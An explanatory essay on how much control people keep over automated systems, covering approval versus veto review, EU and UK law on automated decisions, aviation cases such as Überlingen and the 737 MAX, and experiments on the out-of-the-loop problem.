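Under an approval rule, the reviewer decides twenty cases an hour and the queue grows by twenty. After an eight-hour shift, 160 cases are waiting, and the last to arrive must wait for another eight hours of the reviewer's time. Under a veto rule with a ten-minute window, all forty cases take effect each hour, but the reviewer examines only about half of them. If *a* cases arrive each hour and the reviewer can check *c* of them, where *c* is smaller than *a*, the approval rule adds *a* − *c* cases an hour to the queue, while the veto rule leaves a share 1 − *c*/*a* of the cases unexamined.

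Whether the queue or the unexamined cases are worse depends on the work. If the computer is wrong in one case in ten, and the reviewer catches every mistake in the cases examined, the veto rule lets through two wrong decisions an hour. The approval rule lets through none, but it adds twenty cases an hour to the queue, about eighteen of which the computer had got right. The delay could easily do more harm than the errors for patients in septic shock, but the queue is probably preferable when decisions are irreversible and can wait until tomorrow. Crootof and colleagues include friction among the useful roles a person can play in an automated process.

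Lengthening the window helps only temporarily. If the window is two hours and the reviewer takes the oldest case first, every case that arrives in the first two hours gets checked. After that the reviewer is two hours behind, and half of the new cases run out of time. Adding a second reviewer solves the problem under either rule, because two reviewers can check all forty cases.

Under the veto rule, the machine's decision takes effect unless the reviewer objects. If the reviewer takes an hour's lunch, forty decisions go through, whereas none would under the approval rule. A crashed screen or a full inbox has the same effect as consent. Overload is also much harder to notice under the veto rule because cases keep moving at the normal speed, and managers learn that half of them are going unexamined only if they count how many are reviewed. Under the approval rule, an overloaded reviewer creates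 a queue, and managers hear complaints from the people waiting.

### An approval given without looking

The formal view doesn't account for whether the person actually examines each case. Suppose the same reviewer faces a growing queue under the approval rule, checks nineteen cases properly in 57 minutes, and spends the last three minutes clicking "approve" on the other twenty-one without examining them. All forty take effect. The system is still at level 5 and the reviewer is still in the loop, but the outcome is almost the same as under the veto rule. Later evidence on reliance shows that approvals tend to become routine in practice.

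Baum and Laux accept this. Their definitions describe a person's place in the process, and they separately define a human overseer as someone systematically prepared and positioned to consciously monitor the process and intervene when necessary, so as to substantially reduce the risks from the AI. A reviewer who clicks without reading is in the loop but isn't an overseer. A well-trained person with a veto and time to use it may protect people better than an approval step where approval is always given. That seems right, although the definition depends heavily on the word "substantially", and Baum and Laux admit that nobody has an agreed measure of "safe enough".

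Baum and Laux also ask whether the person's judgement is independent of the machine's. A radiologist who reads a mammogram and considers the patient's history could reach the same view without the computer's marks on the image, but a surgeon who sees tissue boundaries only through a computer-generated overlay could not. Baum and Laux call the radiologist's arrangement complementary and the surgeon's hybrid, and either can occur with the person in the loop or on it. Oversight is awkward when the arrangement is hybrid and the person is on the loop, as when a clinician supervises an intensive-care warning system after years of learning from its alerts which patients look at risk. The clinician has full power to overrule the system, but may judge it by standards learned from it.

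Asking one person to be both gate and overseer creates a similar conflict, because that person has to keep the work moving and also stand back from it. Where a hospital can't avoid this, Baum and Laux suggest that someone independent review the overall pattern of decisions, and that the system show the reviewer where their judgements differ from an independent benchmark.

Legislators can make the problem worse by assuming that adding any person is enough. Crootof and colleagues call this the "MABA-MABA trap", after a nickname for the Fitts list ("men are better at, machines are better at"). Policymakers worry about something algorithms do badly, add a person to make up for it, and don't ask whether the combination works. Crootof and colleagues count over forty government policies in the United States that require people to oversee or take part in algorithmic decisions.

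### "Solely" automated decisions in EU law

Courts and legislators have had to draw their own lines, not always between approval and veto. Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if the decision has legal effects on them or affects them in a similarly significant way. One of the regulation's examples is the automatic refusal of an online credit application.

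An organisation may take such a decision only if it is necessary for a contract with the person, EU or national law authorises it with suitable safeguards, or the person has explicitly consented. In the contract and consent cases, the person must at least be able to obtain human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision.

Baum and Laux think the natural reading of "solely" requires a person in the loop. On that reading, Article 22 requires only formal human involvement, so a lender could satisfy it by paying a clerk to click "refuse".

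The Court of Justice of the European Union ruled out at least one version of this in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), known as the SCHUFA judgment. Verfassungsblog's *To Score Is to Decide* (2023) notes that it was the Court's first opportunity to interpret Article 22. SCHUFA is a German company that calculates scores for how likely people are to repay loans and supplies them to banks and other clients. A woman identified as OQ failed to get a loan after SCHUFA passed on negative information about her. When she asked for her data, SCHUFA told her the score and outlined its method but kept the factors and their weights secret. It also argued that it only supplied information and its clients made the decisions.

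The Court set out three conditions for Article 22 to apply: there must be a decision, it must be based solely on automated processing, and it must have legal or similarly significant effects. The Court read "decision" broadly enough to include the score itself. Nobody disputed that SCHUFA produced the score automatically. On the third condition, the German court had found that banks refused loans to consumers with low scores in almost all cases. The Court therefore held that calculating the score is itself an automated decision where the bank "draws strongly" on it. In its press release on the judgment (2023), the Court describes this reliance as clients giving the score a "determining role".

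The Court was partly worried about a gap in protection. If only the bank's refusal counted as a decision, SCHUFA would owe OQ no explanation because it hadn't decided anything, and the bank couldn't give one because it didn't know how SCHUFA had calculated the score. Classing the score as a decision makes it unlawful unless one of the exceptions applies, and the Court left it to the German court to determine whether German law supplied a valid one.

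The test in SCHUFA depends on how far the bank relies on the score, not on whether someone at the bank takes the final step. In the terms used for the ward, the Court considered effective rather than formal authority. But it gave no figure for "strongly", and the case was easy to classify because the bank followed the score in "almost all cases". A bank that departed from the score in one case in five would be harder to classify. It is also less clear how far the reasoning extends to a bank that calculates its own scores, since there would not be two companies that could each say the other was responsible.

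Rijo (2026), in *Explaining automated decision-making*, connects Article 22 with a fine of €825 million on Uber. The article's wording has been under negotiation since November 2025, when the European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package of changes to EU digital law. The campaign group EDRi, in its *Assessment of the first draft* (2026), reported that a compromise text in the Council, where national governments negotiate, appeared to drop the changes to Article 22.

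### "Meaningful" involvement in UK law

The United Kingdom kept its own version of the GDPR after leaving the EU and has since rewritten this part of it. Under section 80 of the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, fully in force since 5 February 2026, a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement in the taking of the decision". Anyone applying the test must consider, among other things, how far the decision relies on profiling (using personal data to evaluate or predict things about someone).

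The UK test is stricter than a literal reading of "solely", but a decision that fails it faces fewer restrictions. Organisations may now take many solely automated decisions as long as they tell people and let them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the outcome. Tighter restrictions remain for sensitive data, such as health data. Ministers can also specify by regulation what does or doesn't count as meaningful involvement.

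The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, interprets the test in its draft guidance, *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026). The reviewer should assess the decision, have the authority and discretion to change it, understand the system and its limits, and take the relevant data into account. This review has to happen for each decision, before the organisation applies it to the person. Occasional spot checks are not enough, and neither is having designed the system.

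The draft guidance would count the twenty of the forty decisions that went unexamined under the veto rule as solely automated, even though a reviewer was on duty and examined the other twenty. Under the approval rule, it would also count the twenty-one that the reviewer approved without examining. Asynchronous and anticipatory correction wouldn't change this, because neither involves a person in the particular decision before it takes effect.

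The ICO's *Meaningful human involvement* reports something similar among employers. Most of those the regulator spoke to believed their recruitment software only supported decisions, because a hiring manager looked at the scores and selected candidates. In one case study, the software rates each candidate red, amber or green. The manager is trained to review everyone but concentrates on the greens and only glances at the reds before rejecting them. The ICO counts the red candidates' rejections as solely automated, even though a person clicked on each one. Two applicants for the same job can therefore fall under different rules, depending on whether the manager properly considered them.

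The guidance may change. The ICO's consultation on it closed on 29 May 2026, and its report *AdTech 3.0* (2026), published on 13 November, still listed the guidance on AI and automated decisions as forthcoming.

The same Act uses a very different test for the intelligence services. For them, a decision is "entirely" automated only if the process gives no human being an opportunity to accept, reject or influence it. The test depends on whether that opportunity formally exists, so a decision with a veto window that nobody ever uses would appear not to count as entirely automated.

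### Effective oversight under the EU AI Act

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act takes a third approach. It applies to systems the Act classes as high-risk, including many used in recruitment, credit scoring and medical devices. As adopted in 2024, it requires providers to design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. These people must be able to understand what the system can and can't do, watch for signs of malfunction, interpret its output correctly, and stay aware of their own tendency to rely on it too much. They must also be able to disregard or reverse an output and stop the system safely. A separate article requires organisations that use the system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

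Baum and Laux read Article 14 as requiring a working way for a person to intervene, and think this may protect people better than the prior approval that Article 22 seems to require. They say that oversight by definition puts a person on the loop. But Article 14 also contains an approval rule. When a system identifies people remotely by their faces or other physical features, the user generally may not act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it, though the Act allows exceptions for police, border and asylum work.

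Article 14 requires that the overseer actually be able to intervene, so appointing someone to the role isn't enough. But outside the two-person rule, it doesn't require anyone to examine each case. A hospital could comply with a capable physician who lets most doses through unexamined, provided the physician is in a position to catch the dangerous ones. A hospital whose only reviewer had time for half the cases would have difficulty arguing that this condition was met.

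As of December 2026, these duties don't yet apply. They were due to start for many high-risk systems in August 2026, but Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 postponed them. The postponement took effect on 27 July 2026, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus delays key deadlines, introduces new rules*. Article 14 will now apply from 2 December 2027 to the high-risk uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as recruitment and credit scoring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products already covered by EU safety law, which would probably include the ward's dosing system. Systems already on the market by the relevant date are exempt unless their design later changes significantly, but those meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030.

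The tests give different answers about a single case that the reviewer never read:

| Test | Looks at | Approved without reading | Took effect when the veto window closed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baum and Laux's definitions | Form | Reviewer in the loop | Reviewer on the loop |
| GDPR Article 22, read literally | Form | Arguably not solely automated | Solely automated |
| SCHUFA, for a score from another company | Substance | The score is the decision if the user draws strongly on it | The same |
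| UK general test, as the ICO reads it | Substance | Solely automated | Solely automated |
| UK intelligence services test | Form | Not entirely automated | Probably not entirely automated |
| AI Act Article 14 | Substance (ability to intervene) | Depends on the reviewer's training, time and powers | The same |

Tests of form are much easier to apply. An auditor can see from the software whether the pump waits for a click, but no log records whether the person who clicked considered the decision. The ICO found that employers could not consistently show how they kept managers from relying too heavily on the scores. Timing offers some evidence. If a proper check takes three minutes, a reviewer who approved forty cases in an hour can't have checked them all properly.

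## Who may change the division of control, and when may a machine overrule a person?

A hospital might use the approval rule by day and the two-minute veto rule at night. If a senior physician switches between them, people still control the arrangement even while the computer is setting the pump. If the computer switches between them based on its own estimate of how busy the ward is, it can remove the approval requirement without anyone's consent. The authority to change the level of automation is therefore separate from the authority to decide any single dose, and in a sense it ranks higher.

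Sheridan (2011), in *Adaptive Automation, Level of Automation, Allocation Authority, Supervisory Control, and Adaptive Control*, distinguishes "allocation authority", the authority to change the division of control, from the level of automation. He distinguishes both from adaptive control, in which a controller retunes itself as conditions change. An autopilot that adjusts its settings as the aircraft burns fuel uses adaptive control, but the pilot's share of the work stays the same.

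### Adaptable and adaptive automation

Researchers call automation adaptable if the person changes its level, and adaptive if the machine does. Some researchers, including Inagaki, use "adaptive" more broadly, for any reallocation that follows set criteria, such as the operator's workload or performance. He contrasts this with a crew who have prepared an automatic landing when strong winds force them to use a runway without the equipment for one. They have to fly the approach by hand over mountains. The crew have taken over control from the automation, but not in response to anything about themselves, and their workload has gone up.

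Miller (2005), in *Using Delegation as an Architecture for Adaptive Automation*, describes an adaptable system modelled on how a supervisor delegates to staff. The supervisor can give a subordinate any of seven grades of authority, from none to full authority with no duty to report. The grades in between include recommending a plan and acting after approval. Different parts of one job can have different grades. An operator sending a drone to photograph a target might require approval for the take-off, let the drone choose its own route, and accept only recommendations about the photograph. For Miller, authority also depends on how broad the task is and how many resources come with it. A computer that may adjust one pump therefore has less authority than one that may adjust every pump on the ward, even if both work under the same veto rule.

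Delegating takes effort, and operators have the least to spare when they most need help. William Rouse, quoted by Inagaki, pointed out that a person with enough capacity to instruct and monitor an aid could probably do the job without it.

One remedy is to make the choices beforehand, as van Tuijn, van Dijk and colleagues (2026) propose in *Designing by Degree* for naval crews supervising several uncrewed boats. The crew sets the modes before the mission and can lock critical tasks to "human-approved execution", so that nobody can switch them to autonomous mode once the boats are at sea. But in this design a "human-approved" action also goes ahead when a visible countdown expires. That is a veto rule, so a boat could carry out a locked task without anyone having approved it.

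### What triggers a change

Adaptive systems need a trigger for changing the division of control, and the simplest is a critical event, such as an incoming missile. The Aegis combat system on warships has one mode in which it prepares a weapon but an operator has to press the fire button. In another mode it fires by itself, because an operator may not have time to react. Event triggers are fairly easy to build, but they ignore the operator's condition, even though the same event may overwhelm some operators and not others.

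A system can instead measure the operator's task performance or physiological signs such as heart rate and pupil size. This suits individual operators better, but some people dislike constant monitoring, the sensors can react to meaningless fluctuations, and performance drops only after the operator already needs help. Designers can also use a model of the operator to predict overload. Inagaki cites 1999 work by Kaber and Riley that used worsening performance on a secondary task as an early sign that people needed help with the main one.

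Experiments don't clearly favour letting either the person or the computer change the division of control. In a 1991 study by Hancock, Arthur and Caird, participants did several tasks at once, including tracking and allocating resources. They did the tracking by hand, left it to the computer, or chose when to automate it. They allocated resources most efficiently when they had the choice. But Harris and colleagues later found that changes made by the computer could work better when workload jumped unexpectedly, and that tired participants were less likely to switch on automation when they should have.

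Scallen, Hancock and Duley (1995) switched a tracking task between manual and automatic control every 15, 30 or 60 seconds and found that very short cycles disrupted performance. An adaptive system therefore shouldn't respond to every small change in its measurements. On the ward, a computer that changed the approval rule each time a physician's pulse crossed a threshold would leave the physician unsure which rule applied.

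### The case for acting without consent

Many engineers hold that the person must always have final authority over automation, a principle they call human-centred automation. Inagaki and Sheridan (2012) argue in *Authority and Responsibility in Human-Machine Systems* that safety sometimes requires an exception. Their main example is a driver who hasn't braked although the car in front is slowing sharply. The car's computer can sound a warning or apply the brakes.

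Let *d* be the probability that the computer recognises the danger, *n* the probability that it recognises that the driver isn't braking, and *r* the probability that the driver responds properly to a warning. If the two kinds of recognition fail independently, the chances of preventing the accident are

*dnr* with a warning, and *dn* with automatic braking.

Braking can't do worse than the warning, because it doesn't depend on the driver. With the invented values *d* = 0.95, *n* = 0.99 and *r* = 0.8, the warning prevents about 75 percent of these accidents and the braking about 94 percent.

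The computer can also detect danger where there is none. This is equally likely whether it warns or brakes, but needless braking may cause a rear-end collision, while a needless warning is only irritating. How much this matters depends on how rare real emergencies are, which the formulas leave out. Suppose that in 100,000 checks on a driver who isn't braking, ten situations are truly dangerous, and that the computer wrongly detects danger in one safe situation in a thousand. Automatic braking would prevent about nine accidents, compared with seven or eight for a warning, but it would also cause about a hundred unnecessary stops instead of a hundred unnecessary beeps. It could therefore be worse overall, even though it is better in an emergency.

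The computer can reduce false alarms by waiting for more information, but a late warning is of little use to a driver who needs time to react. Automatic braking can wait much longer. The case for automatic action is therefore strongest when the machine can wait until a person no longer has time to act.

Inagaki and Sheridan also consider a driver who starts to change lanes as a faster car approaches from behind. The computer can warn the driver, make the steering wheel stiffer (soft protection), or ignore the steering for a moment (hard protection). Hard protection prevents the most accidents, but if the computer is wrong, it blocks a safe lane change that soft protection would let the driver make by steering harder.

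In driving-simulator experiments by Inagaki, Itoh and Nagai, drivers accepted automatic braking well but did not fully accept hard protection. They had reservations even though hard protection prevented more accidents than warnings did and the simulated computer never made a mistake. Inagaki and Sheridan suggest that people may accept a machine that does what they have failed to do, but resist one that stops them doing what they want. A physician might likewise welcome a pump that responds when a patient collapses with nobody at the bedside, but resent one that refuses an order.

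Whether the pilot or the computer should have authority can change within seconds. If an engine fails during take-off, the pilot should normally stop if the aircraft is below a speed called V1 and continue if it is above it, with only a second or two to recognise the failure, decide and act. In Inagaki's mathematical analysis, the pilot should have authority well below V1, and the computer should have it very close to V1 if the pilot may hesitate. At speeds in between, who should have authority depends on the situation.

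### A model in which only the person can take over alone

Banik and Hovakimyan (2026), in *Principled Authority Switching for Shared Autonomy in Human-Robot Teams*, rank the person above the machine. In their model, either the person or the machine has control at any moment, and both try to minimize a total penalty. That total includes how badly the robot is performing and a penalty for each attempt to change control, with *h* for the person's effort and attention and *a* for the machine's part.

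If the person has control, the machine can take over only when both agree. If the machine has control, the two can agree to return it to the person, or the person can try to take it back without the machine's agreement. That attempt succeeds with probability *p*, which represents how likely the person is to use the override in practice. The person therefore keeps formal authority, and *p* roughly measures how effective that authority is.

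Let *D* be the expected future cost under machine control minus the expected future cost under the person's control. While the machine has control, and compared with leaving things as they are,

- an override by the person alone changes the expected cost by *h* − *pD*;
- an agreed handover changes it by *h* + *a* − *D*.

Overriding alone beats doing nothing when *D* is at least *h*/*p*, and it beats an agreed handover when *D* is at most *a*/(1 − *p*). Both can hold only if

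*p* ≥ *h*/(*h* + *a*).

With *h* = 0.3 and *a* = 0.2, the threshold for *p* is 0.6. A person with *p* = 0.7 should act alone when *D* is between about 0.43 and 0.67. When *D* is higher, the person should get the machine's agreement, which makes the handover certain. Banik and Hovakimyan describe the threshold as the minimum at which human intervention is cost-effective, but it only shows when acting alone can be the best choice. An agreed handover can still be worthwhile when *p* is below the threshold.

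They tested the model on a simulated drone descending to a target height over three seconds. Across 1,000 runs, their policy had an average penalty of 40.5, 6 percent below constant human control (43.2) and 11 percent below constant machine control (45.6). A simple rule that called in the person whenever the error grew too large did worst, at 55.3, partly because it did not account for the penalty for switching.

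The researchers used a second controller in place of a human participant and chose the values of *p*. The formulas also assume that the two sides share a goal, that the costs are known, and that the robot's motion and both controllers follow simple linear equations. A more basic limit is that the machine can never take control from a person who doesn't respond. This rule may suit a robot with an alert supervisor, but it would leave an unconscious pilot in control.

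### Opposite orders at Überlingen

On the night of 1 July 2002, a Russian Tupolev passenger jet and a Boeing 757 cargo aircraft collided near Überlingen in southern Germany, killing all 71 people aboard. Both had TCAS, a collision-avoidance system that tracks nearby aircraft and issues co-ordinated orders to climb or descend. TCAS can't move the controls, so the pilots have to carry out its orders themselves.

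BFU's *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004), the official German investigation, reconstructs the last minute. Forty-three seconds before the collision, a controller in Zurich, who had noticed the conflict late, told the Tupolev to descend. As he finished speaking, TCAS ordered the Tupolev to climb and the Boeing to descend. The Boeing's captain obeyed. In the Tupolev, the copilot pointed out the order to climb, and the instructor in command replied that the controller was guiding them down. The controller then repeated his instruction, and the Tupolev kept descending. Eight seconds before the collision, TCAS ordered it to climb faster.

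The controller didn't know about the TCAS orders. He was working alone at two workstations while a colleague rested, a practice that management had tolerated for years. Maintenance had disabled his visual conflict alert, and a controller in Karlsruhe who saw the danger couldn't reach him by phone. When the Boeing's crew reported their descent, he was dealing with another aircraft and missed the call.

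The BFU concluded that the controller's instruction would have prevented the collision if TCAS had not reacted. The TCAS orders were also designed to separate the aircraft if both crews followed them. The danger arose because one crew obeyed the controller while the other obeyed TCAS.

The rules hadn't settled whether a TCAS order or a controller's instruction took priority. The Tupolev's manual called a TCAS order a recommendation in one place and prohibited manoeuvres contrary to it in another, and the BFU found the international rules incomplete and partly contradictory. There had also been a warning in January 2001, when two Japanese airliners narrowly missed each other after similar conflicting orders (Albright, 2012, *Case Study DHL 611 & Bashkirskie Avialinii 2937*).

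Three months after Überlingen, the BFU recommended that pilots follow TCAS whatever a controller says, unless doing so is too dangerous. International rules now give TCAS orders priority over the controller's. This is a formal authority inversion, since people act on a machine's orders. Inagaki had placed TCAS at level 4 because it only recommends and pilots could disregard it when sure it was wrong. But pilots must normally obey its recommendations, which gives TCAS far more authority than its level 4 classification reflects.

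### Two systems that take the controls

The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) compares a fighter's position and predicted path with a digital terrain map. If the aircraft is about to hit the ground, the system takes control and pulls it up at the last instant. *Auto GCAS-ACAS-ICAS* (Weber, 2024) reports that flying an intact aircraft into the ground accounts for 75 percent of F-16 pilot deaths. The pilot may be distracted, disoriented or unconscious from the force of a turn. *Testers at Edwards meet with Auto GCAS survivor* (Thuloweit) describes a trainee who passed out and survived because the system recovered the aircraft.

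Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS* reports that the automatic ground collision avoidance system has made 12 saves involving 13 pilots. Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* counts 11 aircraft and 12 pilots saved since September 2014, and estimates that the system can prevent 98 percent of ground collisions. These figures come from the system's developers, but the basic case for it is persuasive because an unconscious pilot loses nothing when the machine takes over, and a conscious pilot can override it.

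The Boeing 737 MAX had software called MCAS that could push the nose down by moving the horizontal tail. It was meant to act when the nose was too high relative to the oncoming air, but it relied on only one of the aircraft's two angle sensors at a time. On Lion Air flight 610 in October 2018 and Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 in March 2019, a faulty reading set it off repeatedly. Both aircraft crashed, killing 346 people.

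Pilots could counter MCAS with switches on the control column, but it could start again five seconds after they stopped. To disable it, they had to cut power to the tail's electric trim and turn a wheel by hand, which could take great force at high speed. Boeing had left MCAS out of the pilots' manuals, so the Lion Air crew didn't know what they were countering. The Ethiopian crew cut the power but couldn't turn the wheel far enough, and later switched the power back on.

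| | TCAS at Überlingen | Auto GCAS | MCAS in the two crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time available | About 35 seconds from the order | Almost none when it acts | Minutes |
| Sensing | Accurate enough to give the two aircraft compatible orders | Satellite position and a terrain map | One faulty sensor |
| Override | Easy, since the pilots fly the aircraft | Available to a conscious pilot | Temporary, or difficult to sustain |

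Inagaki and Sheridan's argument supports Auto GCAS well, because that system waits until the pilot has almost no time left. The argument gives little support to MCAS, which acted on a false reading and overruled pilots who were conscious, had minutes to act and were pulling the right way. In Boeing's redesign, MCAS compares both sensors, activates only once each time the nose rises too high, and pushes weakly enough for pilots to counter it with the control column.

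An easy override would have helped the 737 MAX crews, but at Überlingen it let one crew undo a manoeuvre that depended on both crews. Overriding Auto GCAS mainly gives a pilot back control of one aircraft, whereas overriding TCAS also affects whether the other crew can safely follow their own TCAS instructions.

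## Does human performance break down past a certain degree of automation?

A right to override a machine helps only if the operator can tell when to use it and can still do the job by hand. After watching automation do the work, people are often slower to notice faults and worse at manual control, which researchers call the out-of-the-loop problem. *Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problems and the Use of Intermediate Levels of Automation* (Kaber and Endsley, 1997) describes a Boeing 747 that nearly crashed into the Pacific in the 1980s. One engine was gradually failing, but the autopilot corrected for it, so the crew didn't realise anything was wrong. When the autopilot could no longer compensate, the aircraft fell thousands of feet before the crew recovered it.

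Designers want to know whether this problem grows steadily with the degree of automation (how much of the work a system does, and how late in the task), or stays small up to some point and then gets much worse. If there is such a point, they could automate up to it fairly safely, whereas a steady decline would mean that every further step makes performance somewhat worse.

### The first experiments

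In *The Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problem and Level of Control in Automation*, Endsley and Kiris (1995) gave people navigation problems to solve. Some worked without help, and others used an expert system, a program that makes decisions by applying stored rules. Depending on the group, the system recommended a choice, acted once the participant agreed, acted unless the participant vetoed it, or acted alone. The system then failed, and everyone had to decide unaided.

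People who had been using the automation now took longer to decide, and their slower decisions were associated with lower situation awareness. Endsley and Kiris thought the most likely cause was a shift from active to passive processing, because people take in less when they watch a computer decide than when they work out the decision themselves.

*Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids* (Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch, 2012) reports that the loss was greatest with the version that acted after the participant agreed, so it did not simply grow with the level of automation. On the ward, that version would be an approval rule, under which a physician might keep formal authority over every dose and still lose track of the patient.

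Endsley and Kaber then tried all ten levels of their own scale on thirty students. Coloured boxes moved towards the centre of a screen at different speeds. The students were rewarded for eliminating boxes and penalised for letting them reach the centre. There were too many boxes to eliminate them all, so the students needed a strategy. Each student did four ten-minute trials. In two trials, the automation failed three times at random, leaving the student in manual control for a minute each time. In the other two, the experimenters froze the screen three times and asked the student about the state of the task.

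While the automation worked, students dealt with the most boxes at levels 2 and 3, where they chose the strategy and the computer helped carry it out. When the automation failed, they recovered more slowly and dealt with fewer boxes after working at level 3 or level 8. Both levels involved queueing boxes in advance, and Kaber and Endsley suggest that students were thinking about later boxes and overlooked the current situation. Level 3 is near the bottom of the scale, and the student still makes every decision there, so *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* warns against removing people from carrying out the task rather than against high levels in general.

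Situation awareness also did not simply decline as automation increased. Students understood the priorities and progress of their task better when the computer made or shared in the selection, including at full automation. Kaber and Endsley attribute this to the lighter load, which left more time to look at the screen. That may well be right for a ten-minute game with nothing else to do, but a physician on a busy ward would probably spend the spare time on another patient.

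### The lumberjack effect

Wickens and his colleagues call the trade-off between better routine performance and worse failures the lumberjack effect, because taller trees fall harder. They expect more automation to also reduce both workload and the operator's situation awareness, and the loss of awareness would explain why failures do more harm. According to slides from a 2021 presentation at the National Academies, people either look less at the process and miss the failure, or notice it but don't understand what the automation is doing, so they step in too late or do the wrong thing.

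Whether more automation is worthwhile then depends partly on how often it fails. Suppose a more automated pump saves the physician *g* minutes in each routine case, costs an extra *c* minutes in each case where it fails, and fails with probability *p*. It saves time on average if (1 − *p*)*g* is greater than *pc*, which means

*p* < *g*/(*g* + *c*).

If automation saves one minute when it works and adds an hour when it fails, it saves time overall only if it fails in fewer than one case in 61. The failure rate must be even lower if a minute lost in an emergency matters more than a minute saved during routine work.

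The lumberjack effect is also consistent with declines of different shapes. If *c* stays near zero up to a certain degree of automation and then jumps, designers can get most of the benefit by stopping just before the jump, but if *c* rises from the start, they can't avoid the trade-off.

### Eighteen experiments turned into ranks

Onnasch, Wickens, Li and Manzey tested the lumberjack effect in their 2014 meta-analysis. They found 18 experiments since 1990 that had compared at least two degrees of automation. The experiments used different tasks and measures and rarely reported effect sizes, so the researchers ranked the conditions within each experiment, once by degree of automation and again by each result, such as speed or accuracy. They gave two conditions different ranks on a result only if the difference was statistically significant.

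They then calculated Kendall's tau, which measures how well two rankings agree. It takes the conditions two at a time. A pair counts as concordant if the more automated condition also ranks higher on the result, and discordant if it ranks lower. With *C* concordant pairs and *D* discordant pairs,

τ = (*C* − *D*)/√(*mn*),

where *m* is the number of pairs that differ in automation and *n* the number that differ in the result. Tau is +1 if the rankings match perfectly, −1 if one reverses the other, and 0 if neither direction prevails.

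Suppose an experiment compares three aids. After a failure, people who used the two less automated aids do equally well, and people who used the most automated one do worse. Two of the three pairs are discordant and one is a tie, so τ = (0 − 2)/√(3 × 2), or about −.82. The value of τ is the same whether the third group does slightly worse or much worse, provided the difference is significant.

Averaging tau across the experiments gave these results:

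| Result | Experiments | Average τ | Meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Routine performance | 16 | +.51 | Better with more automation |
| Performance after returning to manual control | 9 | −.34 | Worse with more automation |
| Subjective workload | 12 | −.24 | Lower with more automation |
| Situation awareness | 11 | −.29 | Worse with more automation |

More automation clearly benefits routine performance. The evidence on returning to manual control is weaker. Performance declined in five experiments, barely changed in three and improved in one, though the average effect differs significantly from zero. The effect on situation awareness is barely significant, and the effect on workload falls short, with a *t* statistic of −1.28 against the critical value of −1.36 that the researchers list beside it. They also record much higher workload with more automation in Endsley and Kaber's experiment,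 which is hard to reconcile with the pair's own report that workload fell when the computer did the selecting.

The averages therefore give some support to the lumberjack effect, but they can't locate a breaking point. A gradual decline and a sudden drop in performance both produce a tau of −1 if each step down is significant. To find a sudden drop, the researchers had to compare systems on either side of it.

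### The claimed boundary between analysis and action

Onnasch and her co-authors thought they had found the point where human performance breaks down, at the boundary between automation that gathers and analyses information and automation that selects or carries out actions. A system that diagnoses sepsis and leaves the treatment to the physician would cross this boundary if it also recommended a dose.

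For the six of the 18 experiments that compared systems across the boundary, the researchers reported an average tau of +.68 for routine performance and −.90 for returning to manual control, so both halves of the trade-off looked much stronger. They attributed this to the generation effect, in which people remember better what they have produced themselves. By this explanation, an operator who has to choose an action keeps a better grasp of the situation than one whose system chooses it. They concluded that every medium degree of automation has drawbacks, but that operators who may have to take over should keep some part in selecting and carrying out actions.

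The −.90 is much less solid than it looks, because it appears to come from only two of the six experiments, both by the same group. The researchers' table gives a figure for returning to manual control only for a 2012 experiment by Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch (−.816) and one that the same three published in 2011 (−1). The average of these two is −.908. Manzey and Onnasch also co-wrote the meta-analysis, which isn't improper, since specialists often review fields they have contributed to.

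In the 2012 experiment, 56 engineering students looked after a simulated life-support system for a space capsule, with valves, sensors and tanks that sometimes went wrong. A quarter of them worked manually throughout. The rest used one of three aids, which

- diagnosed the fault,
- diagnosed it and listed the right actions, or
- diagnosed it, listed the actions and carried them out once the student confirmed.

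Each student completed five 40-minute blocks. The students with aids did the first and last blocks by hand and the middle three with the aid, so Manzey and colleagues could compare their manual control before and after using it.

While the aids were working, students did best with the most automated one, correctly identifying faults in about 21 seconds, compared with about 28 with the other two. After the aids were removed, all three groups diagnosed faults as well as before, and faster. The groups differed only in how well they kept the oxygen level within its target range while dealing with a fault. Students who had carried out the actions themselves improved considerably at this between the first and last blocks, while those whose aid had acted for them got slightly worse. Manzey and his co-authors called this evidence weak.

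The drop also came at a different point from the claimed boundary. Students whose aid recommended actions did about as well as those whose aid only diagnosed the fault, and the researchers pooled the two groups for the key comparison. If there was a break, it came between recommending actions and carrying them out. The pattern matches the three-aid example above, with a tau of −.82, even though the drop was small.

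The 2011 experiment can't show where performance breaks down either. It used the same simulated life-support system but compared only two aids, one that diagnosed faults and one that also carried out the repairs. With two conditions, a significant difference always gives a tau of +1 or −1, and nobody can tell whether selecting the actions or carrying them out caused it. Participants also did one of their two sessions after more than twenty hours awake, and the researchers linked the greater risk in returning to manual control to sleep loss.

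Without these two experiments, the average tau for returning to manual control is about −.17 across the other seven, which is not significantly different from zero by the same kind of *t*-test. That isn't a reason to discard them, but the overall result depends heavily on one simulated life-support system.

The boundary has somewhat better support when the automation gives wrong advice than when it stops working. In a 2001 experiment by Sarter and Schroeder, which Manzey and colleagues describe, pilots dealt with ice building up on the wings or tail. One aid told them where the ice was, and another also recommended what to do. Both aids helped when they were right, but when they were wrong, pilots did worse than with no aid, especially with the aid that recommended actions. Rovira and colleagues found something similar in 2007 with military command decisions.

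Even here the results aren't uniform. When an aid in the 2012 experiment first gave a wrong diagnosis, six of the 14 students with the diagnosis-only aid accepted it, as did seven of those whose aid also recommended actions and five of those whose aid also carried them out. In an earlier experiment on a similar task, by Lorenz and colleagues, people whose aid acted by itself unless they vetoed it did better after a failure than people with a less automated aid. They had apparently used the waiting time to check its diagnoses, which the others had less reason to do. Manzey and his co-authors caution that time pressure differed between the groups and that practice also affected the results.

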